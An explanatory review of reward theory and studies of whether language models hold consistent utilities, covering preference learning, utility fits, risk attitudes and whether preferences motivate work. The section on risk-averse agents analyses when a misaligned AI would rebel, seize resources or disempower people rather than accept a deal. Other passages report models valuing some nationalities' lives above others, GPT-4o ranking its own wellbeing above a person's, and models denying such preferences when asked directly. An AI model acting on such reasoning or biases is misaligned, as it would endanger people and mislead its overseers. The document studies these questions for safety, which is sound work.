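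Tasks that no reward can express may be common. Abel and colleagues tested randomly chosen tasks in small environments, mostly with four situations and three actions. They found such tasks in nearly all the settings they tried, and the tasks became more common as the acceptable policies became more varied. But people don't choose tasks at random, so we can't infer from this how often designers will face the problem.

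The designer can solve the lamp problem by letting the robot observe the hall lamp from the kitchen. The reward for switching on the kitchen lamp can then depend on whether the hall lamp is off. Rewards can express more goals as the designer adds more of the past to the current situation. But if the designer adds the entire history, Shah's construction applies and a reward can fit any behaviour.

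### A condition about time

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which preferences a Markov reward can express. The preferences must satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions and a fifth, called temporal γ-indifference. Preferences that satisfy all five have a utility function of the form

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where t is one step, h is everything that follows, r(t) is the reward for the step, and γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts what comes later.

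The fifth condition requires that adding the same step before any two futures multiplies the difference in their utilities by γ(t). Suppose a courier robot is equally likely to have to deliver medicine or an ordinary parcel, and it must stop to recharge before one of them. If γ is 1 for the stop, the robot must be indifferent about which delivery the stop delays. If γ is 0.9, and the medicine is worth 10 and the parcel 2, the delay lowers the medicine's value by 1 and the parcel's by 0.2. The robot can then prefer to delay the parcel, but the delay must reduce each delivery's value by the same proportion.

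Multiplying by γ can shrink a difference but never reverse it, so the condition excludes a simple taste for variety. Someone may want meat for dinner after a fish lunch and fish for dinner after a meat lunch, so at least one of the lunches must reverse the preference they would have had without it. In the lamp task, switching on the hall lamp also reverses which kitchen action is better. Monkeys that lost interest in grape juice as they drank it would also violate the condition, unless the description of their current situation included how much they had drunk.

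An agent that meets only the first four conditions can still have a reward at each step, defined as the change in utility from that step. But computing this reward may require remembering the whole history.

Some goals don't meet all four of the original conditions. Suppose a company wants as many deliveries as possible, provided its average energy balance isn't negative. Plan A makes 5 deliveries with a balance of 0, while plan B makes 8 with a balance of −2, so the company chooses A. If each plan is mixed equally with plan C, which makes 1 delivery with a balance of +2, the mixture with A averages 3 deliveries and a balance of +1. The mixture with B averages 4.5 deliveries and an acceptable balance of 0, so the company now prefers it. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that a goal with a limit on an average can't always be reduced to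 a single reward.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) advises designers to recognise what they give up when they express a goal as a reward. The completeness axiom, for instance, excludes goals that treat happiness and justice as impossible to compare. The paper also says that the independence axiom excludes risk-sensitive goals. The axiom does exclude some, including those that follow Allais's pattern, but an agent with a concave utility function can be cautious without violating it.

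Such caution can still be hard to express through a reward for each step. If an agent's utility is the square root of its total resources, starting from nothing and gaining 4 units and then 5 gives it a utility of √9 = 3. Rewarding it with the square root of each gain would give √4 + √5, or about 4.2. An agent rewarded this way is cautious about each gain separately, as the monkeys seemed to be about each delivery of juice. To make it cautious about the total, the designer would have to make the reward depend on what the agent already has.

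### One score for every answer

Developers often train language models on human comparisons. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A common method, called the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that each answer has a score r and that the probability of someone choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

Developers estimate the scores from people's choices and train the model to give high-scoring answers. The formula implies the same rule for multiplying odds that Lak and colleagues applied to monkeys' choices.

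The method therefore assumes that all answers to a prompt lie on one scale and that people's choices are transitive on average. If people choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 60% of the time, no set of scores fits those choices. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every comparison. Such a cycle could arise even if each person ranked the answers consistently, just as a group of worms could produce a cycle among odours even if each worm ranked them consistently.

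In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) object that comparisons between answers reveal too little about how much better one is than another. Suppose two developers agree about which answer to every prompt is better, but one cares more about medical questions and the other about creative writing. Their comparisons would be identical, so any algorithm that uses only comparisons would give them the same model, even if they want different ones. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no such algorithm can always find the model a developer likes best.

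The Bradley–Terry model estimates the strength of a preference from how often people choose each answer, which can be misleading. Nearly everyone would choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and nearly everyone would choose accurate medical advice over dangerous advice, but the second difference matters far more. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair of answers, so developers can't directly measure how often people choose each one.

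Whitfill and Slocum asked five people how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, and collected more than 25,000 judgements. The participants reported that this took about 6–10% longer than choosing between the answers. The researchers then compared training on these amounts with a standard method that uses only the choices.

| Measure | Choices only | Amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the better answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
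| The same, weighted by the amount people would pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Picked the better answer when the difference was one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The new method did better where more was at stake and worse on style, as its designers intended. But nobody actually paid, and the method assumes that a $5 improvement is worth five times as much as a $1 improvement. Whitfill and Slocum suggest also measuring preference strength with choices between lotteries, which would be similar to measuring a monkey's utility for apple with gambles on raisins and cereal. The two methods may give different results, as choices between sure amounts and choices between gambles did in experiments with monkeys.

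Cardinal feedback makes the scale more informative, but using it still means assuming that a scale exists. Whitfill and Slocum's proofs assume that the developer's preferences satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. A developer who wanted to drop transitivity could instead look for a model, without using scores, that no other model beats in more than half of comparisons. In the cycle above, a model that always gives answer A would lose to one that always gives C 60% of the time. A model that gives each answer a third of the time would win half of its comparisons against a model that always gives the same answer, so the developer could choose it even though no answer is best.

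### Coherent agents can disagree about risk

Two coherent agents can want more of the same resource and behave very differently. Suppose each can have 40% of the resource for certain or take an even chance of getting all or nothing. One has linear utility and the other has square-root utility, and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 for both. The sure share is worth 0.4 to the linear agent, so it gambles, but √0.4, or about 0.63, to the square-root agent, so it takes the sure share.

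Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, including Thornley, argue in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) that this difference could matter for safety. An AI system with goals its developers didn't intend might either try to seize resources or make a deal with people for a smaller share. Trying to seize resources is usually riskier, so a risk-averse system would be more inclined to make a deal.

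The researchers chose constant absolute risk aversion, under which an agent's attitude to a given gamble doesn't depend on what it already has. One such utility function is 1 − e^(−2x). The table shows the smallest guaranteed share of the resource that different agents would accept instead of a 50% chance of getting all of it.

| Utility function | Agent starts with nothing | Agent already has ten times the resource |
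|---|---|---|
| x | 50% | 50% |
| √x | 25% | 49% |
| 1 − e^(−2x) | 28% | 28% |

The agent with square-root utility becomes almost risk-neutral about this gamble once it is rich, and would then turn down the 40% deal. The agent with constant absolute risk aversion would still accept it.

Deals with such an agent could cost very little. Suppose it is just cautious enough to be indifferent between taking and refusing Rabin's bet, an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110. It would then prefer about $760 for certain to an even chance of any sum, however large, and about $5,100 for certain to a 99% chance of any sum. Such caution would be odd in a person, but it could be useful in an AI system that might otherwise try to take over.

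However, risk aversion makes a system prefer a deal only if the deal is safer than rebelling. If the agent with square-root utility is sure of getting its 40%, it will rebel only if its chance of success is above 63%, compared with 40% for the agent with linear utility. A sufficiently capable system might exceed that 63% threshold. The agent also has to trust people to keep their promise. If rebellion has an even chance of success, it will accept the 40% deal only if it thinks there is at least a 79% chance that people will honour the deal. If it expects people to delete it whatever it does, it has nothing to lose by rebelling. And if it sees people as the main threat to what it already has, caution could give it a reason to disempower them.

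The curve also has to apply to whatever the agent ultimately wants. An agent that is cautious about money but ultimately wants paperclips, and values each one equally, might still gamble everything on a plan to make more of them.

Dhoot and colleagues found that training can make language models more risk-averse. They trained four models to behave like a written description of a character with constant absolute risk aversion over its own resources. The models never saw the format of the test questions during training, but did about as well as models trained directly on that format. On questions unlike those in the test, two of the four did better than the directly trained models. This suggests that they learned something more general than how to answer one kind of question. The results are weaker evidence about how the models would act given a real opportunity to seize resources.

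## Do language models choose by a single scale of value?

A language model that has to choose between two unlike things, such as a kayak and a carbon tax, will give an answer, even though few developers set out to teach it which is better. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether many such answers fit a single utility function. They studied 23 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that the larger models' answers came closer to fitting one.

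### Turning forced choices into utilities

The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They gave a model two of these at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments, they asked each question ten times and presented the options in both orders.

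They then fitted a statistical model in which an outcome's utility varies a little from one choice to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If both spreads are 1, a model chooses x 76% of the time when its mean is 1 higher than y's, and 92% of the time when it is 2 higher. The formula does the same job as the Bradley–Terry formula for scoring answers, with slightly different noise.

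Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so the researchers asked about only some of the pairs. They started with random pairs, then focused on outcomes that seemed close in utility or that they had rarely compared. To check the result, they used the fitted utilities to predict choices they had left out of the fit. If a model's answers were unrelated to each other, the utilities could not predict those choices.

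### What changes as models grow

Mazeika and colleagues measured the models' capability by their scores on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects. The predictions were more accurate for more capable models, and preference cycles were rarer. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes produced a cycle, compared with 25% if a model chose at random.

Larger models were also more decisive. The researchers treat this as a sign of complete preferences, but repeating a forced choice can't distinguish indifference from a preferential gap.

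The tests with gambles are more informative, because the utilities fitted to a model's choices between sure outcomes don't necessarily show how it treats risk. The researchers had models compare outcomes with gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and used those comparisons to fit a utility for each gamble. They then calculated the average utility of the gamble's possible outcomes. In larger models, the gamble's fitted utility was closer to this average.

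The same was true when the models had to work out the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of individual candidates winning. A model could not get this right just by applying a formula to percentages in the question.

This tests the strongest version of a common scale. The trend supports that version more than Bujold, Seak and colleagues' results with monkeys do, but a falling average error doesn't show that the models satisfy the independence axiom. A common-consequence test would be more demanding.

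Mazeika and colleagues also looked for utilities inside the networks. They trained a simple formula, called a linear probe, to predict an outcome's utility from a network's internal activity as it processed a description of that outcome alone. In larger models, the probe predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. The networks' activity therefore contains information about an outcome's rank before any alternative appears, somewhat like the activity of offer value cells in monkeys.

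However, a probe can find information that the network never uses to choose. It might, for instance, detect how pleasant a description sounds. A better test, like the electrical stimulation experiments in monkeys, would be to change the internal activity by a known amount and check whether choices shift as the utilities predict.

The fitted utilities also predicted some of the models' answers to open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility in more than 60% of these questions.

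### Exchange rates between lives

The best-known use of these utilities is to compare how much a model values different people. For each group X, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different numbers of people, N, and fitted the curve

U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X.

The curves give exchange rates between groups. In GPT-4o's choices, one life in Japan was worth roughly ten in the United States, and one atheist's life was worth roughly ten Christians' lives. GPT-4o also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers note that the model may deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked directly.

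An exchange rate of ten to one could come from an extreme bias, or from a slight bias in a model whose choices depend little on numbers. If two groups have the same slope a, and their values of b differ by d, the exchange rate is e^(d/a). The table shows how the exchange rate changes with the slope when d is fixed at 0.23.

| Slope a | Extra utility from saving 100 people instead of 10 | Exchange rate |
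|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 10 to 1 |

In the last row, the difference between 10 lives and 100 affects the model's choices as little as which group those lives belong to. That would be a serious flaw in a system that makes decisions about people's lives, but it is a different flaw from valuing some people ten times as much as others.

The logarithm is also a strange way to value lives. If the same curve applied to gambles, a model would be indifferent between saving 100 people for certain and a coin flip that saves either 1 or 10,000, even though the coin flip would save about 5,000 people on average.

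Newer models also have unequal rankings. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, June 2026) reported results for DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. The outcomes about nationality described saving between 1 and 60 people from a given country. Each model's three highest-ranked outcomes involved saving 60 people from countries such as Ethiopia, Bangladesh or Yemen, while its lowest-ranked outcomes involved saving one person from countries such as Russia, Saudi Arabia or Norway.

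The models may produce these rankings without valuing some people's lives less than others. A model might assume that a sick person in Ethiopia is less likely to get treatment than one in Norway, so outside help would make more difference in Ethiopia. An experimenter could test this by stating that nobody in either country would survive without help.

### Wording and the order of the options

A model with a scale of value should give similar answers however someone phrases the question. Mazeika and colleagues tested this in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, changing the labels, and placing the questions after long software logs. They also changed "Which option do you prefer?" to "Which of these choices would you select?" The utilities remained highly correlated throughout. This suggests that the broad ranking is stable, but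 a high correlation across outcomes of very different value can occur even when the model reverses its ranking of outcomes that are close in value.

The order of the options mattered more. When GPT-4o had no strong preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". The researchers averaged over both orders, which turned such answers into an even split and made the fitted utilities better at predicting choices. They conclude that a model that always answers "A" is expressing indifference.

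That conclusion is slightly too strong, because averaging would also improve the predictions if a model defaulted to answering "A" whenever two outcomes were close, or if it had a preferential gap between them.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) measured this habit more directly. At each step, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token (a word or part of a word) it could produce next, then converts the scores into probabilities. At the standard setting, the odds of answering "A" rather than "B" follow the Bradley–Terry formula, so scores of 3 and 1 give odds of about 7.4 to 1. Researchers can read an open model's scores after asking a question once, but they usually have to estimate a closed model's odds from repeated answers.

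Buchanan and Foster prove that this rule is equivalent to a standard economic model in which an agent adds random noise to each option's utility and chooses the option with the highest total. The equivalence holds whatever the scores are, so it doesn't show that a language model has stable preferences. Similarly, Rohin Shah's utility function fits any agent, so it doesn't show that the agent has a goal. The scores are evidence of a stable utility function only if they agree across separate questions.

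In their July 2026 study, Buchanan and Foster asked models to choose between investment portfolios, given each portfolio's expected return and standard deviation. They tested seven open models (Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 4 31B, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Ministral 3 8B, and Qwen 3 8B and 14B) and five closed ones (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite). A perfect score in the table is 1.

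| Test | What a consistent model would do | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Valid answers | Answer only "A" or "B" | 0.76 to 1.00 |
| Identical options | Choose each of two identical portfolios equally often | 0.00 to 0.84 |
| Dominance | Favour a portfolio with a higher return and less risk | 1.00 in every model |
| Transitivity | Favour a over c if it favours a over b and b over c | 0.86 to 1.00 |
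| Continuity | Pass through indifference as one portfolio gradually improves | 1.00 in every model |
| Irrelevant options | Keep the same odds between two portfolios after the addition of a worse third one | 0.12 to 0.92 |

Buchanan and Foster call the first test completeness, but a model with a preferential gap could pass it by answering "A" or "B" every time. A model that answered the third question at random would score about 0.5 on the transitivity test.

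The models did worst when the options were identical. Claude 4.5 Haiku's score of 0.07 means it favoured one label about 96% of the time on average. Llama 3.1 8B had the best score, equivalent to favouring one label 58% of the time.

The test with an irrelevant option is strict. A score of 0.5 means that adding the third portfolio changed the odds between the other two by a factor of three, but the model could still prefer the same one. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' rankings were fairly stable but the strength of their preferences was not. That instability is a problem for the statistical method in *Utility Engineering*, which infers the size of the difference in utility between two options from how often a model chooses one over the other.

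Favouring one label does no harm when the portfolios are identical. To test whether it affected real decisions, the researchers swapped the portfolios' positions and checked whether an open model chose the same position both times. This never happened in 1,260 pairs where one portfolio was clearly better. It happened in 14% of pairs where a higher return came with more risk, and in 42% of pairs where the portfolios had about the same utility. In those cases, a user who asked only once would get an answer that depended on the order of the portfolios.

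When Buchanan and Foster asked four models to explain their reasoning before answering, the preference for a position became stronger in three and changed direction in the fourth, Qwen 3 8B.

### How much risk models accept

Buchanan and Foster described each model's attitude to risk by fitting the utility function

V = m − β(s² + m²),

where m is a portfolio's expected return in percent and s is its standard deviation. A positive β means that the model is risk-averse, and a larger β means that it is more so. Every model had a positive β, from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. The two models would make opposite choices between these portfolios:

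| Portfolio | Expected return | Standard deviation | V with Qwen 3 8B's β | V with Ministral 3 8B's β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 6% | 10% | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| Riskier | 12% | 30% | 8.8 | 0.1 |

A person who let a language model invest for them could therefore end up with a very different portfolio depending on which model they used.

The wording of the question could matter just as much. When Buchanan and Foster presented the same information in a more compact layout, Llama 3.1 8B's β fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015, which is almost risk-neutral. That drop changes the implied choice in the table from the safer portfolio to the riskier one. Other models were steadier. Gemma 4 31B's β stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 across three versions of the question. Some models, then, may have no single attitude to risk, even within one task.

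Training can also change these attitudes to risk. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B towards a β of 0.0001 and another towards 0.0045. On new questions, they measured 0.00009 and 0.0046. Both copies chose between identical portfolios almost equally often, because the training penalised favouring a label. This adds to Dhoot and colleagues' evidence that developers can choose a model's attitude to risk, at least within one kind of task.

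Neither *Utility Engineering* nor the portfolio study reports a model that seeks risk when the stakes are small and avoids it when they are large, as the monkeys did with juice. The portfolio study could not have found this pattern because it fitted a single β to each model, so the fitted curve bends the same way at every return. It also expressed returns as percentages of a portfolio of unspecified size, so the stakes never changed.

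An experimenter could look for the pattern by repeating the bisection method with sums of money, from a few cents to millions of dollars. With open models, they could find each certainty equivalent precisely by adjusting the sure amount until the two answers had equal scores, after correcting for the order of the options. But a model that switched from seeking risk to avoiding it might be imitating how people write about money, so the experimenter should also test unfamiliar rewards.

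### Do models work harder for outcomes they prefer?

The models gave up nothing to make the choices described so far. An animal's preferences affect what it will work for as well as what it picks, and people who worry about the exchange rates between lives usually fear that a model might act on them. Zhou and Ackerman therefore tested whether seven models would do better work to bring about outcomes that the models ranked highly.

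They first measured each model's utilities in four domains: saving people of different religions, saving animals of different species, saving people from different countries, and political policies. Each domain contained 136 to 168 outcomes. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model in every domain.

In three of the domains, part of this accuracy must come from the numbers in the outcomes, because the models almost always ranked saving more members of a group above saving fewer. Policies have no such numbers, but the average accuracy for them was still 92.1%. The researchers fitted utilities separately in each domain, so the results don't show whether a model values pandas and tax policies on the same scale. The mixed outcomes in *Utility Engineering* are better evidence on that question.

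The models then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, and reports on technical incidents, and translated passages from Chinese to English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version and from the bottom third of the same domain in the other. Three other language models compared the two pieces of work without seeing the promised outcomes.

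Zhou and Ackerman used the same procedure to test three other changes to the prompt. The table shows how often the first version won, excluding ties.

| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7% to 53.6% |
| Strong request for effort or no request | 76.8% | 71.8% to 81.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" at the task | 61.2% | 57.1% to 65.7% |
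| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7% to 45.3% |

The high-ranked outcomes made no reliable difference for any model on any task, whereas the request for effort did in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. The request had the largest effect on essays, with a win rate of 84.0%, and the smallest on translations, with 61.8%.

The judges declared ties in more than half of the 8,400 comparisons between high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes. A win rate leaves out ties, so it can exaggerate small differences. Even so, the comparisons with a winner were evenly divided, which makes the absence of an effect more convincing.

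Larger gaps in utility did not reliably raise the win rate, which suggests that the gaps were not simply too small to matter. The models also had room to improve, since asking them for more effort produced work that easily beat their work under the ordinary prompt. Offering a high-ranked outcome produced work no better than the ordinary prompt did, with a win rate of 48.6% against it. The result was similar for essays when the models could reason before writing.

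Results were similar on tasks with objectively correct answers. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the models solved 57.7% when offered a high-ranked outcome, 59.5% when offered a low-ranked one, and 57.3% when offered none.

### An absence of motivation, or an unconvincing reward?

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these preferences do not act as incentives for the models, and suggest that preference tests do not detect desires like those of animals. The evidence supports the first conclusion well for this kind of prompt. The second is harder to establish because the models had little reason to believe in the sponsor.

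In the animal experiments, the rewards were real, and a monkey that pushed a heavy joystick had received juice for it many times before. Without that experience, it wouldn't have pushed harder for a picture of juice, just as the language models didn't write better essays to save a giraffe. The models never saw a sponsor pay for anything, and nothing suggests that their training had ever linked better essays to saving giraffes.

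The harmful outcomes partly answer this objection. They were as hypothetical as the good ones, yet they made the models' work worse, so the models did not ignore everything the prompt said about consequences. But developers train models not to assist with harm, and a weaker essay may be a mild form of refusal. Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals before comparing the work, but reluctance would be difficult to remove. The harmful-outcome comparison also used a prompt with no outcome as the alternative, unlike the main comparison.

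The response to being asked for effort isn't clear evidence of motivation either. The request made essays about 17 words longer and incident reports about 66 words longer, and the judges tended to favour longer work. A model could make these changes by following an instruction, without wanting to win. The experiment therefore shows that the quality of the work could change and that the judges could detect it, but it doesn't show a model working for something it values.

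It's also possible to prefer an outcome without working harder for it. A professional translator might much prefer that a prize go to one charity rather than another, but translate equally carefully for both. Developers train language models to give useful answers for any purpose that isn't harmful, so it would not be surprising if the models' effort didn't depend on their preferences either.

A model's preferences may influence what it recommends more than how well it performs tasks. According to Zhou and Ackerman, *When do LLM preferences predict downstream behavior?*, by Katarina Slama and colleagues (2026), found that models' donation advice and refusal patterns matched their preferences, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

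The null result is only partly reassuring. Zhou and Ackerman argue that preferences that seem misaligned are not necessarily a safety concern, because they don't motivate behaviour. But if a hospital asked a model which patients to treat first, a choice based on such preferences would itself be harmful, even if the preferences motivated nothing else. The researchers also left out the most capable models of the time because of cost, and they acknowledge that preferences might affect behaviour in settings they did not test.

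A better test of motivation would make the consequences real and let a model choose how much work to do. For example, an experimenter could have the model choose between writing a one-page summary, which sends $10 to a charity it ranks low, and writing a longer report, which sends $10 to a charity it ranks high. The model would first see records of earlier payments. The experimenter would then vary the length of the report until the model chose each option equally often, much as Burrell and colleagues measured how much juice made up for a harder push. If the model always chose the report, no matter how long it was, the extra work would apparently not matter to it. If it always chose the summary, its preference between the charities would be too weak to make it do even a little more work.
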